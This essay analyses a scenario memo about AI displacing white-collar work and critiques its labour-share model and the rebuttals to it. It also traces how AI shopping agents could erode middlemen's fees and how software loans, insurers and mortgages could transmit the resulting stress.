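−(d × f′ − ρ′ + β × c)

Here d is the level of adoption, f′ is how strongly AI progress displaces work, ρ′ is how strongly it creates new tasks, β is the strength of the feedback and c is the propensity to consume out of wages. A negative result means departures shrink and the economy is stable. In the formula, stronger displacement and stronger feedback make the economy more stable, but Chen describes the opposite in the text.

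The original equations support the text's account of the feedback. With Chen's value of 0.85 for c, a fall of 1 percentage point in the labour share reduces household spending by 0.7% of output. If companies' expectations do not change, this creates a shortfall of about 0.7%, which takes another 0.21 points off the labour share each year. The feedback is therefore destabilising, and nothing in the corrected derivation offsets it. Any fall keeps growing if expectations are fixed, while the feedback vanishes if they are accurate. For the decline to slow and settle, the model would need something else, such as falling wages that make people cheaper to employ. Chen lists wages among the influences on displacement but leaves them out of this step.

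His critical rate is unreliable for the same reason, and it also doesn't match his simulations. With his own values, the formula gives a critical rate of about 44% a year, or slightly more once new-task creation is included. Yet he describes the scenario with 40% growth, which is below that rate, as explosive.

The simulations can still be useful, because much of the decline does not depend on the feedback. If displacement is proportional to AI progress, the 20% scenario removes 2.4 points from the labour share each year once adoption reaches its ceiling (0.8 × 0.15 × 20). New tasks restore about 0.5 points a year at first and 1 point by the tenth year. Over a decade, the labour share would fall from 56% to about 39%, a drop of 30%, without a spiral. Chen gives a range of 20-40% for this scenario in one passage, but in another he describes a collapse towards zero without government help,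 which would need the feedback. The labour share can therefore fall a long way without the feedback if AI removes work several times faster than new work appears, though both speeds are assumptions.

### The Citadel Securities rebuttal

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the memo's assumptions about speed two days after publication. In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Frank Flight (2026) noted that economists struggle to forecast employment even two months ahead, and he questioned treating a hypothetical Substack post as the final word on the future of work. He argued that AI was spreading too slowly, and needed too much computing power, to cause the collapse the memo describes.

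His first evidence was the job market. Unemployment was 4.28%, and job postings for software engineers on Indeed had risen 11% in a year. These figures were a good answer to anyone who thought AI was already eliminating programmers, but Lichtenberg presented them as contradicting the memo, which he described as insisting that software jobs were "currently collapsing". The memo dates the collapse in postings to November and December 2026, and its narrator, writing from June 2028, ends by reminding readers that for them it is still February 2026 and the loops have not begun. Figures from February could show that the scenario had not started, but could not rule out that it would start later.

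Flight then cited a survey of American adults that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis uses to track AI adoption. He argued that if mass displacement were close, the share of people using AI at work every day would be rising sharply, but it was roughly stable. The survey is better at measuring how many workers use AI than how many AI has replaced. If a company replaces ten customer-service workers with an AI agent, none of those ten will report using AI at work. In the memo, AI coding tools also improve suddenly in late 2025, after companies have set their 2026 budgets, so even in that scenario not much would have changed by February.

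Wage data were also inconclusive. Chen compared 22 broad groups of occupations and found that pay grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in the groups most exposed to AI. But pay in those groups had also grown more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before tools such as ChatGPT existed, and the change between the two periods was not statistically significant. He found no significant link between exposure to AI and employment growth.

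Flight argued more broadly that AI might help to improve itself without spreading through the economy at the same pace. Adoption of new technologies has usually followed an S-curve, because companies need time to reorganise, regulators intervene, and later users gain less. This is a strong objection to the memo's timetable, but an S-curve does not by itself prevent a crisis. Chen also assumes one, and his worst scenarios happen on its steep middle section. The dispute is about how steep the curve is and where it levels off. Flight's argument depends on adoption taking long enough for workers and governments to adjust, while the memo's scenario depends on most large companies changing within about two years.

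Of the rebuttal's arguments, the rising cost of computing power comes closest to identifying a natural limit on layoffs. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than the economy now uses. That demand would raise the price of computing, and companies would stop replacing people with AI for any task where AI cost more. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example with seven companies, raising the annual cost of AI from $30,000 to $60,000 per worker replaced reduces automation from 65% of tasks to 35%.

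How soon this would happen depends on the size of the original saving. The memo's product manager earns $15,000 a month and AI does the work for $200, so the price of AI would have to rise 75-fold before she was cheaper. AI has also tended to get cheaper, and Chen assumes its cost falls by 30% a year. A shortage of chips or electricity could still slow the memo's scenario by limiting how much computing power companies could buy at any price.

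Flight cited Microsoft Office as a precedent. People had feared that it would replace office workers, but it made them more productive. He also cited John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that people would work fifteen hours a week by the early twenty-first century. Keynes was right that productivity would rise, but people chose to consume more instead of working much less. Flight wrote that successive waves of new technology over the past century have been just enough to keep growth in rich countries near 2% a year. He suggested that AI might do no more than offset ageing populations, climate change and declining global trade.

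The comparison with Office assumes that AI will remain a tool people use. In the memo, agents prepare reports without the accountants who used Office to do it. History also includes long periods when workers gained little. Lichtenberg reported that Robert Allen, the economic historian who named the Engels' pause, believes the United States and Britain have been in another one since the early 1970s. But employment and consumer spending grew over those decades.

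Flight saw early signs of new work in rising applications to start businesses and in hiring to build data centres. Both offset some job losses, but a founder with several AI agents may hire nobody, and the construction jobs end once the data centres are built.

He concluded that AI could cause a lasting fall in demand only if five things happened together: adoption sped up considerably, AI replaced nearly all labour, governments did not respond, investment absorbed very little of the profits, and computing power grew without limit. Requiring all five is too strict. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a shift of only 3 percentage points of income from workers to owners cut output by 7% when interest rates did not adjust. In the memo's scenario, the crash happens with about 90% of the workforce still employed. The conditions about governments and investment are much stronger objections to that scenario,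 because either government action or investment could replace the missing spending without slowing AI.

### Whether new work would appear

Citrini Research accepts that technology has created more jobs than it destroyed for two centuries. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for twenty years. The narrator objects that every new job "required a human to perform it." In the scenario, a displaced programmer cannot move into managing AI systems, because AI already does that too. AI does create some new occupations, including prompt engineers and infrastructure technicians, but it makes dozens of old roles obsolete for each new one, and the new ones pay much less.

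The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replied with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that people can have useful work even if AI is better at everything. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as a person at coding and 10 times as productive at caring for patients. Care that takes a person one hour would take AI six minutes, in which it could do coding that would take a person ten hours. A person who provides that care gives up only one hour of coding, so less coding is lost when people provide the care.

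This argument depends on AI capacity being scarce. Using AI to provide care means giving up some of its coding only if there is not enough computing power for both. If more can be added cheaply, AI can do both jobs, and employers will not pay a person more than the AI alternative costs. If AI costs $2 an hour, people could still find work, but only at about that wage. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall and sees this as the adjustment that keeps people competitive. But lower wages also mean less spending, which is the memo's concern. His argument is therefore strongest in the scenario Flight describes, where computing power remains expensive, and weakest in the memo's, where AI gets cheaper every quarter.

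Albrecht also points out that the memo leaves out the effect of falling prices. When AI makes a service cheaper, people buy more of it, which can preserve jobs. But if AI lets one accountant do the work of five, customers must buy five times as much accounting to keep all five employed. Demand might grow that much for software or legal advice, which many people and small businesses have gone without, but customers are unlikely to file five times as many tax returns.

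Customers can also spend what they save on something else. Barro imagines families taking better holidays, renovating their homes, or sending their children to summer camp for six weeks instead of three. He acknowledges that the new jobs may not be in the parts of the economy where AI is eliminating old ones. The memo's pessimism is justified only if workers change occupations slowly or are badly paid when they do, and some evidence supports this. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research showing that displaced workers have suffered large, lasting earnings losses, and that the creation of new work has not always kept up with automation over the past four decades.

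An industry can disappear without causing a recession. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Paul Krugman gives the example of video rental shops, which were everywhere in 2005 but disappeared within a few years because of streaming. He expects people outside the affected industries to spend more as AI lowers prices, unless the people and companies that lose out have so much debt that they must cut their spending sharply. He sees no evidence of debt on that scale, although heavy borrowing by software companies and homeowners is central to the later part of the memo.

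Video rental was a tiny part of the economy, while white-collar workers, according to the memo, hold half of American jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary spending. Albrecht objects that the memo still takes most of its examples from a few software companies, though the economy has 160 million workers and 6 million firms. Hospitals, building sites and government offices change much more slowly. A hospital, for example, cannot replace its nurses at a mid-year budget review.

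The memo's scenario requires fewer job losses than this contrast suggests. Raising unemployment from 4.3% to 10.2% would leave about 9.5 million more people out of work. If all of them came from the white-collar half of the workforce, that would be about 12% of those workers in a little over two years. New occupations that took twenty years to develop would arrive too late for most of them, but they might find work in existing ones, since job openings in construction, healthcare and the trades remain relatively stable even in the memo's scenario.

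## AI shopping agents and the companies that earn fees as middlemen

Besides the layoff spiral that lowers household income, the memo describes a second mechanism, in which AI agents reduce what middlemen can charge households. Citrini Research argues that the American economy spent fifty years building a "giant rent-extraction layer" on human limitations. People are busy, they trust familiar brands, and they accept a bad price to avoid more clicks. An AI agent can check five sellers for every box of protein bars. In the memo, agents also work in the background without being asked, challenging unused memberships and introductory prices that double after the trial.

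Chen turns this into a formula for a middleman's margin:

margin = m₀ + γ × φ

Here m₀ pays for real work such as delivery, φ is friction (the effort of searching, comparing and switching), and γ is how much margin each unit of friction supports. Suppose a company keeps $10 of each $100 sale, and $6 of that depends on customers not shopping around. If agents remove half the friction, the company keeps $7, and if they remove all of it, $4. Chen expects some friction to remain because of regulation, legal liability, long contracts and physical networks. He gives rough estimates for seven American industries:

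| Industry | Yearly revenue | Part of margin due to friction | Overall exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software priced per user | $300 billion | 60-80% | High |
| Management consulting | $330 billion | 50-70% | High |
| Travel booking | $60 billion | 60-80% | High |
| Card payments | $120 billion | 40-60% | Moderate |
| Financial advice | $120 billion | 30-50% | Moderate |
| Insurance broking | $50 billion | 40-50% | Low to moderate |
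| Legal services | $370 billion | 30-50% | Low to moderate |

If all the friction disappeared, these industries would lose roughly $600-860 billion of their $1,350 billion in revenue, or 2-3% of a $30 trillion economy.

### Software renewals

In the memo's software example, a salesperson expects a large company to accept the usual 5% price increase. The company's procurement manager mentions talks with OpenAI about building a replacement and gets a 30% discount. On a $500,000 contract, the supplier would receive $350,000 instead of the $525,000 it expected. Suppliers of simpler products, such as Asana and Zapier, do worse.

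Layoffs reduce the bill further. A client that cancels 15% of its per-user licences, as ServiceNow's customers do in the memo, and also gets the 30% discount pays about 60% of its old bill (0.70 × 0.85). It can cancel those licences without replacing the software. Ten days before the memo, the technology analyst Ben Thompson blamed flat headcount and per-user pricing, not a failed business model, for the pressure on software companies, according to a podcast summary, StationLM's *Cheeky Pint* (2026). A supplier could respond by charging for the work its software does.

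Van Geelen told Odd Lots that he did not expect large companies to write their own systems of record, the software that holds essential data such as accounts. But he thought buyers could threaten to do so to get a better price, "even if they're bluffing". He also thought suppliers of these systems could gain, since AI reduces their programming costs. He called the memo's timetable "probably aggressive".

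A customer that only threatens to replace its software keeps the old supplier, so a count of companies that had switched would miss much of this effect. Renewal prices would be better evidence, but the memo's only example is an invented negotiation. Replacing software is harder than copying its features, because the customer must then maintain the new software, keep it secure and fix it when it fails.

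### Delivery apps

Citrini Research's main consumer example is the delivery company DoorDash. In the memo, developers use AI to launch dozens of rival apps, which pass 90-95% of the delivery fee to drivers. Drivers look for jobs on twenty or thirty apps at once, and customers' AI agents choose the lowest fee and fastest delivery. DoorDash's margin almost disappears. Customers pay less, and drivers keep more of the fee until self-driving vehicles replace them.

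Alap Shah, the memo's co-author, described another version in a post covered by Stocktwits' *DoorDash Moat Under Threat?* (2026). He put DoorDash's take at 25% of an order, including charges to both the customer and the restaurant. ChatGPT could instead send the order straight to the restaurant for a 7% fee and let drivers bid for the delivery. The restaurant's fee would fall from a typical 15% to 7%, and the customer would save 11%. For food with a menu price of $100, his percentages imply roughly this split:

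| | Customer pays | Restaurant keeps | Middleman takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | $113 | $85 | $28 |
| ChatGPT | $100 | $93 | $7 |

Drivers would still need to be paid, so any part of DoorDash's $28 that now goes to them could not be saved. ChatGPT would also become a middleman with its own habitual users. Shah thought the plan would work only once AI apps handled enough orders, probably in 2027.

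Van Geelen conceded to Odd Lots that a delivery company's real protection is its drivers and customers, not its code. But he argued that an agent buying a burrito would pick the cheapest, regardless of which network was largest. The interviewers objected that comparison sites had existed for almost as long as the internet. He replied that visiting one takes effort, while telling a phone to find the best price takes very little.

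Customers want more than a low price, however. The essay *The phone company always wins* agrees that an agent can easily list every restaurant in an area, but argues that managing reputation is much harder. A new app has no record of which drivers arrive late or which restaurants get orders wrong.

DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, has made a similar case. In Restaurant Business' *Why DoorDash isn't afraid of AI shopping agents*, he promised that the company would be the best at handling the "end-to-end job". On an earnings call in May, Customer Experience Dive reported, he asked what use it was to find an item that DoorDash could not deliver. Marketplace sales rose 37% in the first quarter, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Grocery Growth Fuels 37% Marketplace Sales Jump*. That growth shows customers were not leaving in early 2026, but it is weak evidence about a threat that Shah expected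 in 2027.

Thompson was blunter about the memo itself in *DoorDash*, a reply published in his newsletter, Stratechery. Its summary says the piece will explain why the company "is going to be fine". Betteridge (2026), in *The fundamental error that doesn't exist*, quotes his argument that DoorDash created a market by bringing restaurant meals to people's homes, finding restaurants new customers and giving millions of drivers work. In this view, DoorDash's power comes from the value it provides. Betteridge answers that a company can create value first and exploit its position later, as Uber did when it offered rides below cost, then raised prices and squeezed drivers' pay once it dominated its main markets. Both accounts can be true of the same company. An agent can undercut the part of the fee that exceeds the cost of a reliable delivery, however the company earned its position.

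### Insurance and house sales

Insurers in the memo earn 15-20% of premiums from customers who renew without checking other offers, or $300-400 a year on a $2,000 policy. An agent that compares policies every year removes this income. The agent needs the customer's personal details, quotes for equivalent cover and permission to switch. If insurers use profits from loyal customers to fund discounts for new ones, those discounts will shrink once everybody switches, and people who already shop around could pay more.

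Citrini Research imagines the commission for a buyer's estate agent in large cities falling from 2.5-3% to under 1%. An AI agent that replaces the estate agent must be able to judge prices, prepare an offer and search the listings databases that estate agents share. The industry has some control over its replacement because an AI agent without access to those databases would miss homes for sale.

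In MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets*, doctoral researcher Peyman Shahidi says people use human middlemen because they cost less than doing the job yourself, know more, or have done it many more times. AI could match all three advantages for research and paperwork, but it would help less with a damp basement or a seller who wants to talk to someone in person. Shahidi's co-author Ben Manning suggests that AI agents could reduce demand for human apartment brokers while increasing demand for AI apartment-finding services, so some of the brokers' fees might go to those services instead.

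### Card fees

Shops pay 2-3% of each card purchase in fees, most of which go to the bank that issued the card. In the memo's scenario, AI agents avoid these fees by paying with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Banks would then lose income that funds their rewards programmes. American Express would suffer most because its white-collar customers would also be losing their jobs.

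To pay with stablecoins instead of a card, a shopper's agent needs a stablecoin wallet and a shop that accepts the tokens. The shop pays the card fee, so an agent looking for the lowest price has no reason to avoid cards unless the shop passes on some of the saving through a lower price.

Chen's figures suggest that shops and shoppers may save little by switching from cards to stablecoins. Suppose the card fee on a $100 purchase is $2.50. About $1 returns to the shopper as rewards, so the shop and the shopper together lose about $1.50. Converting ordinary money into stablecoins and back costs $0.50-1.50, which leaves them a joint saving between nothing and $1. The card fee also includes about $0.30 for fraud protection, which the shop or shopper would have to replace or do without. The saving would be larger if both kept their money in stablecoins and rarely converted it.

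Chen expects any shift to be gradual. He estimates that stablecoins settled $390 billion in 2025, compared with more than $10 trillion in card payments a year.

### Whether companies can keep agents out

Technology writers call the general threat to these companies the "DoorDash problem". When an AI agent stands between a company and its customers, the company can no longer show them advertisements, loyalty offers and extras. Feedbagel's *AI Browsers as Intermediaries* reports that Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the agent in its Comet browser. MBI Deep Dives' *Solving the "DoorDash Problem"* advises Amazon not to open its inventory to ChatGPT, because purchases there would replace some of Amazon's own business. It also argues that rivals would struggle to match Amazon's selection and delivery speed, so an agent shut out of Amazon would be less useful to shoppers.

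A shop can also admit agents on its own terms. Walmart let Meta's agent, Muse, help customers find Black Friday deals through a system called the Agent Gateway, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). A company that controls such a system could charge for access or limit price comparisons.

However, many agents shop through a site's ordinary pages, as a person would. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) tracks orders placed by AI agents across the online shops that use its fraud-prevention service. In the week of 23 November, 80% of these orders came from agents using ordinary pages. The other 20% came through protocols that let agents order directly from participating shops. Forter, which sells tools for telling good agents from bad ones, warns that shops blocking automated browsers will turn away paying customers. A dominant shop can probably do without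 those orders, but a small one competing on price has more reason to let the agents in.

### How much agents were buying by late 2026

AI agents placed 197 times as many orders on Forter's network over the Thanksgiving weekend as in the 2025 peak season. Muse, which Meta launched in September, accounted for 53% of agents' orders in the final week of November, followed by Grok with 19% and ChatGPT with 18%. Angelo (2026) reported in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* that the cybersecurity company Cheq had recorded a 100-fold increase in agent traffic in 45 days.

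These increases started from almost nothing. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts agents' share at 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value. The two figures probably don't describe the same set of purchases. In Forter's data, the average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases, so agents' share by value should be higher than their share by number. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a much lower share, one order in 6,150, or about 0.016%.

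Far more people used AI to decide what to buy than to make the purchase. Manic reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used it to decide. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) found that traffic from AI services to American retail sites rose 91% in a year. Most of those visitors presumably completed the purchase themselves. Huxiu's explanation is that online shops had already made paying easy, while choosing a computer or planning a trip still takes hours.

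AI shopping agents may affect companies that earn money by influencing customers' choices before they affect those that earn it at the checkout. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports that agents are less susceptible to advertisements designed for people, which supports the memo's premise. But an agent that fills in a shop's usual payment form does not avoid the card fee.

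In the memo's scenario, using AI agents has become normal by early 2027. Agents' orders on Forter's network grew 16-fold in the 90 days to 29 November. Another 16-fold rise would bring their share to about 6% or about 0.3%, depending on whether the starting estimate is 0.4% or 0.016%. Growth may be slower than that, since the launch of Muse accounted for much of the autumn's rise.

### Who gains from lower fees

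A fee that a middleman loses is money that somebody else keeps, and whether household spending falls depends on who that is. Suppose again that workers spend 80 cents of each dollar and owners spend 20 cents, and that the customers who save money are mostly workers. The table shows three ways a $100 cut in fees could affect household spending:

| Who loses $100 | Who gains $100 | Change in household spending |
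|---|---|---|
| The middleman's owners | Customers | +$60 |
| The middleman's workers | Customers | $0 |
| A software supplier's workers | The owners of its corporate clients | −$60 |

The memo's consumer examples mostly fit the first two rows. Cheaper insurance, deliveries and house sales would hurt particular companies and their employees, but would not by themselves reduce total spending. However, worried customers might save the difference instead of spending it, and a middleman that had borrowed heavily might default on its loans.

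Software renewals fit the third row and are better support for the slump in the memo's scenario. Companies buy both software and consulting, which together account for nearly half of the revenue in Chen's seven industries. These companies could still pass their savings on through lower prices, and would have to if their competitors did.

There is little sign so far that shopping with AI makes people spend less. In PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026), shoppers who used AI for all or most of their purchases expected to spend 46% more than average. They may have planned to buy more anyway.

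## From lost salaries to private credit and mortgages

In the memo, layoffs lead to a financial crisis because well-paid office workers do much of the country's spending and owe much of its mortgage debt. The software companies that sell to their employers have also borrowed heavily.

### Who does the spending

The memo's claim that the top 10% of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending probably comes from Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm. Fox Business' *America's wealthiest households driving nearly half of consumer spending* reported Moody's estimate as 49.7%, up from about 36% three decades earlier. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) gave 49.2% for the second quarter of 2025. Rounding these figures up to "more than half" makes little difference, but other methods produce a share about half as large,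 which is a bigger problem for the claim.

Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, compared the methods for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Moody's uses data on wealth and financial assets to estimate how much each income group saves, then counts the rest of the group's disposable income as spending. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks households what they spent, but its survey captures less than 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts and probably misses many of the very rich. An experimental government series combines the survey with the national accounts.

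| Source | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The memo | More than 50% | About 65% |
| Moody's, late 2025 | More than 45% | 59% |
| Dallas Fed, 2020-25 average | – | 57% |
| Experimental government series, 2023 | 25.7% | – |
| BLS survey, 2024 | 23% | – |

According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), Mark Zandi, Moody's chief economist, has more confidence in the upward trend than in the levels. But the trend is also disputed. In the experimental series, the top 10%'s share of spending was slightly higher in 2000 than in 2023. The Dallas Fed used a method similar to Moody's and found that the top 20% already accounted for 53% of spending by the 1990s.

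Chen uses a range of 47-65% for the top 20%'s share of spending and attributes the low end to survey methods. The BLS figures suggest an even lower share. If the top tenth accounts for 23% of spending and the next tenth spends no more than that, together they account for at most 46%.

The top 10% also differ from the office workers in the memo. Moody's top group starts at a household income of about $250,000, so the memo's product manager, who earns $180,000, would belong to it only if someone else in her household earned well. Many of the richest households live partly on their investments, which layoffs do not reduce directly. Their spending would be at greater risk after the memo's market crash in November 2027.

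### From a 2% job loss to a 3-4% fall in spending

Citrini Research claims that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by "something like" 3-4%. Discretionary spending is money for things households can do without, such as holidays and restaurant meals. The memo does not show how it reached the figure. Even if 2% of white-collar workers, who drive about 75% of this spending in the memo, stopped it completely, the total would fall by only 1.5%:

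0.02 × 75% = 1.5%

Layoffs concentrated among the best paid could explain the whole gap only if those workers had spent 2 to 2.7 times as much as the average white-collar worker. Senior product managers might have spent that much, but in the memo AI also replaces customer-service staff, who earn much less.

A more likely explanation is that people who keep their jobs also spend less out of caution. They account for 73.5% of discretionary spending, so they would have to cut theirs by 2-3.4% to make up the missing 1.5-2.5 points. If laid-off workers only halved their discretionary spending, the others would have to cut by about 3-4.4%. The memo describes employed professionals "spending like they might be next". The claim is plausible, but most of the fall could come from fear, which might fade if layoffs slowed.

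If the entire rise in unemployment in the memo's scenario fell on white-collar workers, about 12% of them would lose their jobs. The memo assumes that discretionary spending falls by 1.5-2% for every 1% drop in white-collar employment, so spending would fall by 18-24%.

Chen estimates that a 10% fall in the income of the top 20% would reduce total consumption by 4.7-6.5%, similar to the fall in the 2008-09 crisis. This assumes that spending falls in proportion to income, but high earners can usually save less for a while. If they cut their spending by only 5%, total consumption would fall by 2.4-3.3%.

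### Loans against software subscriptions

According to the memo, private credit grew from under $1 trillion in 2015 to more than $2.5 trillion in 2026. Much of it paid for leveraged buyouts of software companies, in which a private equity firm buys a company largely with borrowed money that the acquired company then owes.

Lenders usually base the size of a loan on EBITDA, a company's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. A growing software company may have very little EBITDA because it spends heavily to find customers. Some lenders therefore look at annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the company's current subscriptions. A company with 1,000 customers paying $100,000 a year each has $100 million of recurring revenue, and a lender might advance $200 million against it. If the customers stay, the company can later spend less on sales and use the money to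 pay its debts.

The 30% renewal discount in the memo would cut revenue from $100 million to $70 million. If costs stayed at $80 million, the $20 million surplus would become a $10 million loss before interest.

Citrini Research uses Zendesk as its example. By its account, the real 2022 buyout included a $5 billion loan led by Blackstone, with Apollo, Blue Owl and HPS among the other lenders. It puts the debt at roughly 25 times EBITDA, which implies EBITDA of about $200 million. Interest at 9% would be $450 million a year, so the loan made sense only if Zendesk grew quickly. In the memo's fictional September 2027, AI agents answer customers' questions without Zendesk's software, the company breaches its loan terms, and lenders value the debt at 58 cents on the dollar.

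The lenders' loss would be $2.1 billion, less than 0.1% of all private credit. Losses across the whole software industry would be much larger. In the memo, executives at Blackstone, KKR and Apollo put software at 7-13% of their assets. 龙, citing a Wall Street Journal analysis, reported in August 2026 that software made up more than 20% of the loans in many private-credit funds. If software made up 20% of the $2.5 trillion in private credit and those loans also lost 42% of their value, lenders would lose $210 billion, or about 8% of all private credit.

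Even that need not cause a crisis, because most private-credit funds have investors who commit their money for seven to ten years and cannot withdraw it early. These funds can hold bad loans, renegotiate them and wait. The memo's narrator agrees that the losses "should have been survivable".

### How "permanent capital" could be forced to sell

Citrini Research argues that part of what private-credit firms call "permanent capital" belongs to people saving for retirement through life insurers, which must follow capital rules.

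Apollo bought the insurer Athene, KKR bought Global Atlantic, and Brookfield bought American Equity. These insurers sell annuities, contracts that turn a saver's money into regular payments later. Each parent company invests the money in loans it arranges itself and earns a management fee. The insurer keeps the difference between the interest on the loans and what it owes savers.

An insurer must also hold capital, its owners' money, to absorb losses. Suppose it has $10 billion of private loans and $400 million of capital, exactly the 4% that regulators require. If the loans start to look riskier and regulators raise the requirement to 8%, the insurer could find another $400 million, or it could sell half the loans to bring the requirement back down to $400 million. But if buyers will pay only 90 cents on the dollar, selling $5 billion of loans creates a $500 million loss, more than all its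 capital. This can happen even if savers have not withdrawn anything.

In the memo, offshore reinsurance makes this worse. The American insurer passes its risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. The two have the same parent, but the reinsurer is in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, where the rules require less capital. A 6% loss would make an insurer with $5 of capital for each $100 of loans insolvent, but not one with $8. The offshore reinsurer also brings in outside investors through separate companies, so nobody can tell quickly who will bear a loss.

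Capital rules also give reason to doubt the memo's crash. They protect savers if regulators tighten them early, and phasing in the change can keep insurers from all selling at once. In the memo, regulators act in November 2027, when the market is already seizing up. British regulators have started sooner. According to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), they reviewed funded reinsurance, a similar way of passing on risk, found that the rules did not properly reflect its dangers, and proposed changes.

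American insurers may have less room for losses. In November, the Federal Reserve found that leverage at the largest life insurers remained historically high, according to a summary by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Chen notes that international regulators had raised concerns, independent of AI, about private credit's debts, valuations and links with insurers. AI would add a shock that hits many seemingly unrelated borrowers at once.

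In 2026 the pressure to withdraw appeared in funds sold to wealthy individuals, which the memo barely considers. City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up ‘shadow banking’ stress test* (2026) reported record outflows from such funds at Blue Owl and Blackstone, and sharp falls in both firms' own shares. These funds typically let investors withdraw up to 5% of the fund each quarter, so at most about 19% can leave in a year. The Bank of England found that the caps had largely worked but could encourage investors to ask for their money before others used up the quota.

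Slow valuations add to that incentive. Chen writes that private-credit funds typically report values 60-90 days late and base them on models instead of market prices. If a fund values its loans at 92 cents when they are worth 80, everyone who leaves at 92 takes money from those who stay. The gap is wider in the memo, where managers mark loans down to 85 cents when they would be valued at 50 based on comparable public companies.

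### Software lending in 2026

Private-credit defaults rose during 2026, but mostly outside software. Randall (2026), in *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges*, reported in August that defaults at funds run by Ares, Blackstone, Blue Owl and Golub were at their worst since 2021. The troubled loans were reportedly mainly in healthcare and in industries hurt by oil prices, though fund managers and analysts worried that software would be next.

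The investment bank Houlihan Lokey found that the default rate rose from 0.8% to 1.5% of outstanding loans between the second and third quarters. *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) attributes about 98% of the increase to breached loan conditions, which often end in a waiver and no loss. Healthcare had the highest rate, at 4.6%. The bank blamed companies that had borrowed too much to buy others, and said these companies were generally not shrinking. This ordinary debt problem does not support the memo's story about AI.

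Default rates can also understate trouble because some borrowers have extended their loans or arranged to add unpaid interest to the debt. A company that borrows $100 million at 12% and pays nothing for two years will then owe about $125 million, but it may not have defaulted.

Loan prices were a clearer sign of trouble in software. EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears* (2026) reported that yields on software loans rose from around 9% early in the year to more than 13% in November. The gap between these yields and those in the wider market for loans to heavily indebted companies grew from about one percentage point in January to more than three, so a general rise in interest rates does not fully explain the increase. A loan's yield rises when its market price falls, but the borrower pays the higher rate only when it takes out a new loan. About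 $65 billion of software debt comes due in 2028 and 2029, and roughly $45 billion of that is rated B- or lower, well into the speculative range. Replacing a $1 billion loan at 13% instead of 9% would cost a company an extra $40 million a year.

Lenders had become more careful by the autumn. *Private Credit* (Vukelj, 2026) reported that direct lending to software companies owned by private equity was declining, with a few exceptions. According to *Private debt managers filter AI risk in software lending* (Shperlik, 2026), lenders were keeping loans small relative to company value and relying on direct measures of cash flow. These precautions help more with new loans than with those made before 2022, when software companies were worth more. They also make it harder for weak companies to refinance.

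Opinions within the industry differed. 龙 quoted Blue Owl's co-chief executive, Marc Lipschultz, as saying that software companies were among its most profitable borrowers. David Golub of Golub Capital thought the credit cycle was not especially bad but would have winners and losers. Apollo's *The Distress in Software Is About To Get Worse* attributed the distress to both AI disruption and persistently high interest rates. High rates are an important difference from the memo, where bond yields fall before the defaults begin. Because borrowers in 2026 faced both pressures, AI alone cannot explain the higher yields on software loans.

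The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) still listed private credit as vulnerable, but found that the British financial system had been resilient and spillovers between markets limited. The Bank's Governor, in a letter to Baroness Noakes, put British banks' exposure to private-market funds and the heavily indebted companies behind them at £173 billion, or 8% of their total wholesale lending commitments. A 10% loss on that exposure would be about £17 billion.

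The Bank's main concern about AI in November was the borrowing that pays for data centres. It warned that this "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" financing was connecting more of the financial system, so that stress in one part was more likely to reach others. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that figure for the largest American banks, although the total includes big technology firms and electricity companies. Data-centre loans would be most at risk if AI earned less than investors hoped. In the memo's scenario, software loans fail because AI works too well, while data-centre businesses continue to thrive, so a lender with both kinds of loan would have some protection.

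### Mortgages that were sound when signed

American households owe about $13 trillion on their homes. A lender checks a borrower's income when it makes a mortgage, then relies on that income for up to thirty years. Citrini Research blames earlier mortgage crises on reckless lending, rising interest rates or the collapse of a region's main industry. The borrowers in the memo have excellent credit scores, made 20% down payments and reported their incomes truthfully. Their loans become risky later because well-paid office work disappears.

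In the scenario, homeowners who lose their salaries keep paying their mortgages at first by borrowing against their homes, running up credit-card debt, withdrawing retirement savings and cutting other spending. Mortgage figures therefore look healthy for a while, even as shops and restaurants lose business. By June 2028, missed payments have risen in a few cities with many technology and finance workers, but remain well below 2008 levels.

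Chen estimates how quickly the risk of default could grow with this formula:

chance of default = Φ(−ln(r) ÷ 0.20)

Here r is income divided by debt payments, 0.20 is his assumption about how much incomes vary, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. At his starting value of r = 1.5, the chance of default in a year is 2.1%. A 20% pay cut raises the chance to 18%, and a 30% cut raises it to 40%.

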